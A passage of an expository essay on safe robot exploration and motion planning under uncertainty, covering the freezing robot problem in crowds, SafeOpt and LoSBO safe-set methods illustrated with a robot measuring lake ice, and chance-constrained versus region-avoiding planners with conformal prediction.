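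*L2B* (2020) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once an area becomes crowded enough, and the robot stops or makes a long detour. *Frozone* (2020) adds that the robot may move back and forth indefinitely.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument from earlier research that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even if it knows exactly where each person is going. Better predictions shrink the circles the robot must avoid, but the gaps between people may still be too narrow for it. People get through by making room for each other, and a robot that predicts each person's path separately, as if nobody will react to it, leaves out this cooperation. The proposed remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner can account for others stepping aside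 a little. This makes more paths available, but the prediction may be wrong if, for example, someone is looking at a phone and doesn't step aside.

Other remedies do not rely on such predictions. *Frozone* identifies pedestrians who are likely to block the robot, calculates the zone where it would get stuck, and steers it around that zone. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square meter. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely without people's help. In *L2B*, the robot asks nearby pedestrians to clear a path, so before it commits to a route, it gets new evidence about whether they will move.

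A robot that freezes follows a form of the worst-case rule and assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't true in a doorway during an evacuation.

### Exploring outward from a safe place

Nearby places tend to be similar, so an agent can sometimes do better than treating all unobserved ground alike. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best option without trying any whose value is below a safety limit. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful.

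The method also suits a robot that measures ice on a frozen lake. Suppose it needs ice at least 10 cm thick, and the thickness never changes by more than 2 cm per meter. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. Start with at least one place that is known to be safe, such as the ice at the shore.
2. Use the measurements so far to calculate a range for the thickness at each safe place. SafeOpt does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every place, with smaller margins near past measurements.
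3. Add a new place to the safe set if the lower end of the range at some safe place, minus the most that the thickness could fall over the distance between them, is still at least 10 cm.
4. Within the safe set, find the places that might have the thickest ice, and the places that might make new ground safe if their true thickness is near the top of its range.
5. Measure whichever of these places has the widest range, and repeat.

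In symbols, step 3 requires

lower bound − L × distance ≥ h,

where L is the steepest possible change and h is the safety limit. For the robot on the lake, the first few steps might go like this:

| Distance from shore | Range for thickness | Safe to go further by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 15–17 cm | 2.5 m |
| 2.5 m | 13–15 cm | 1.5 m |
| 4 m | 10–12 cm | 0 m |

The robot has to stop at four meters because the ice may be only 10 cm thick. But if the true thickness is 12 cm, another meter would be safe, so it is worth measuring again. If the new measurement narrows the range to 10.8–11.6 cm, the robot can move 0.4 meters further. If the ice ahead is actually too thin, the robot will never cross it, even if there is thick ice beyond. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt will come close to the best option that an agent can reach safely.

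The ranges in step 2 are the probabilistic part. Sui and colleagues proved that all of them contain the true values throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability the user chooses. If δ is 1%, the whole exploration has at least a 99% chance of being safe, so the risk doesn't build up the way it did for an agent that forms a separate belief about each step.

This probability covers only measurement errors. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies SafeOpt to robots, points out that its proof makes no probabilistic assumption about the unknown function, so an opponent could have chosen the function, as long as it is smooth enough. SafeOpt treats that smoothness as certain. In the terms used earlier, the smoothness assumption is an outright belief that serves as a premise.

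The original algorithm also assumes that the agent can try any safe option at any time, but a robot has to travel to each place and may be unable to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the approach to a simulated Mars rover that fails if it tries to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. A rover that only avoids steep slopes could roll down a gentle one into a crater and be unable to climb out. The extended method therefore also requires a safe way back from each place the rover visits.

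Such caution can cause a robot to miss much of the available reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) tested this method on a grid of 40 by 30 cells made from real Mars elevation data. A rover using the method earned 34% as much reward as one that knew in advance which cells were safe and rewarding. Part of the gap arose because the method was designed to explore, not to collect rewards. A newer algorithm that pursued both goals earned more.

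SafeOpt would not help in the cave. A pit has a sharp edge, so the robot cannot tell from a clear square how near the next pit is, and the safe set would never grow.

### When the ground is less smooth than expected

Suppose a warm spring under the lake makes the ice get thinner by 5 cm per meter instead of the 2 cm the robot assumes. The robot measures 14 cm of ice at 2.5 meters from the shore and moves 1.5 meters farther out, as its rule allows. The ice there may be only 6.5 cm thick. The robot's calculation doesn't reveal this danger, and its 99% guarantee doesn't apply when the assumed rate is wrong.

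Besides the limit L on how steeply the function can change, SafeOpt needs a second smoothness assumption, an upper bound on the function's norm. The norm measures how large and irregular the function is by the standards of the Gaussian process, and the bound on it determines how wide the ranges in step 2 must be. Engineers can often estimate a maximum slope, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no practical way to derive the norm bound from what engineers know.

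According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had used a rule of thumb instead, such as a range of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. To test how this affects safety, they ran SafeOpt on an artificial function 10,000 times with each of three settings. Where a setting used a failure probability δ, they set it to 1%.

| How SafeOpt set its ranges | Runs with an unsafe choice |
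|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Norm bound set to a quarter of the true norm | 1,338 |
| True norm | 0 |

All three results come from the same function, so the exact rates would differ for other functions. In a related test with 100 functions, the two-standard-deviation ranges failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average, but the rate varied widely between functions. A designer who tried the rule of thumb on a few functions with low failure rates could easily conclude that it was safe.

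*PACSBO* (2024) notes that too low a norm bound can make exploration unsafe, while too high a bound makes it overly cautious. With a high enough bound, the ranges become so wide that the safe set stops growing and the robot explores no further.

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm for safety at all. It assumes a maximum slope L and a maximum measurement error E, and adds a place to the safe set if

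measurement − E − L × distance ≥ h.

The true value at the measured place is at least the measurement minus E, and it can fall by at most L × distance between there and the new place. If both limits are correct, every choice is provably safe, with no failure probability δ. The robot still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure next, but if the Gaussian process is wrong, the robot loses time instead of falling through the ice. Fiedler and colleagues couldn't prove that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases, though none came up in their experiments.

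LoSBO would not have saved the robot from the spring, because it relies on the same limit of 2 cm per meter. Its advantage is that someone who knows the lake can check this limit. Fiedler and colleagues reject learning the limit from measurements taken during exploration, because the robot would already need to know where it could measure safely.

Other researchers still try to learn the norm from data. *PACSBO* does so, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. This result would remove the main obstacle if its assumptions hold in practice, but the early measurements all come from places already considered safe, which may be smoother than the ground ahead. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type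 algorithms in practice while they depend on a norm bound.

Another option is to accept some failures. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposes replacing the norm assumption with conformal prediction, and uses a target for the share of unsafe trials. This could suit film recommendations, but not a robot that sinks on its first failure.

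### Capping the probability or avoiding a region

Many robots must move among obstacles whose positions they know only roughly. One kind of planner calculates the probability of a collision on each path and rejects any path where it exceeds a limit, such as 1%. Another draws a region around each obstacle, large enough to contain the obstacle with high probability, and stays out of that region.

When the robot knows the positions well, the two approaches give similar paths, but the paths differ more as the errors grow. Suppose a robot is about to drive straight at the estimated position of a thin post and will hit the post if their centers come within 0.3 meters of each other. The error in the post's estimated position follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation in every direction.

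| Position error | Collision probability at the estimated position | Collision probability over the whole pass | Clearance needed to avoid a 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 99% | Over 99% | 0.6 m |
| 0.5 m | 16% | 45% | 1.8 m |
| 2.2 m | 0.9% | 11% | 7.0 m |

In the last row, a planner that checks each moment separately against a 1% limit lets the robot drive straight at the post. The probability at each moment is low partly because the robot doesn't know where the post is, as with the diluted collision probabilities of satellites. It is also misleading because the robot could hit the post at any point on its path, not only at the estimated position. Checking the whole pass fixes the second problem but not the first, because with a position error of 25 meters, the probability for the whole pass would also fall below 1%.

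A planner that avoids the region doesn't make this mistake, but it has to stay seven meters from the post, so it would stop in a corridor. When a robot has poor data, using the probability limit is therefore more dangerous, while avoiding the region is more likely to leave the robot stuck. With either method, the robot should slow down and observe the post again if it can.

The region can also be guaranteed to contain the pedestrian's future position. If a pedestrian can't move faster than 2 meters per second, a circle of radius 4 meters around them contains everywhere they could reach in the next two seconds. Staying out of it is provably safe for those two seconds, as long as the assumed maximum speed is right. But since most people don't suddenly run sideways, a region based on how pedestrians usually move would be much smaller.

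Conformal prediction can supply such regions from past cases, without assuming a bell curve. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies it to uncertainty about the robot's own movements, for example because its wheels slip. The method compares the paths a simplified model predicts with the paths the robot takes, and uses the differences to set a safety margin.

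In a simple version, an engineer records 99 practice runs and notes the robot's largest deviation from its planned path in each. If the 95th smallest of these is 40 cm, the planner enlarges every obstacle by 40 cm on all sides and then plans as if the model were exact. On a new run of the same kind, the robot has at least a 95% chance of staying within 40 cm of its plan from start to finish, so the probability of a collision is at most 5%. This method combines the two kinds of planner, because avoiding the enlarged obstacles also keeps the collision probability under a limit. Because the engineer uses the largest deviation in each run, the planner does not have to add up separate risks for each moment.

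As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds only on average, so a robot that usually runs on dry floors could meet the 5% limit and still collide often on wet ones. The 40 cm margin may also keep the robot out of a narrow doorway that it could usually get through.

Moving obstacles make the average harder to rely on. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two planners for such settings and describes conformal prediction as a basis for "provably safe" motion planning. This is a weaker kind of safety than being safe in every state that remains possible, because a conformal region leaves out some outcomes by design. Regions calibrated on recordings of people walking among other people may also be wrong once a robot joins the crowd, because people may stop to look at it or step into its path to see what it does.
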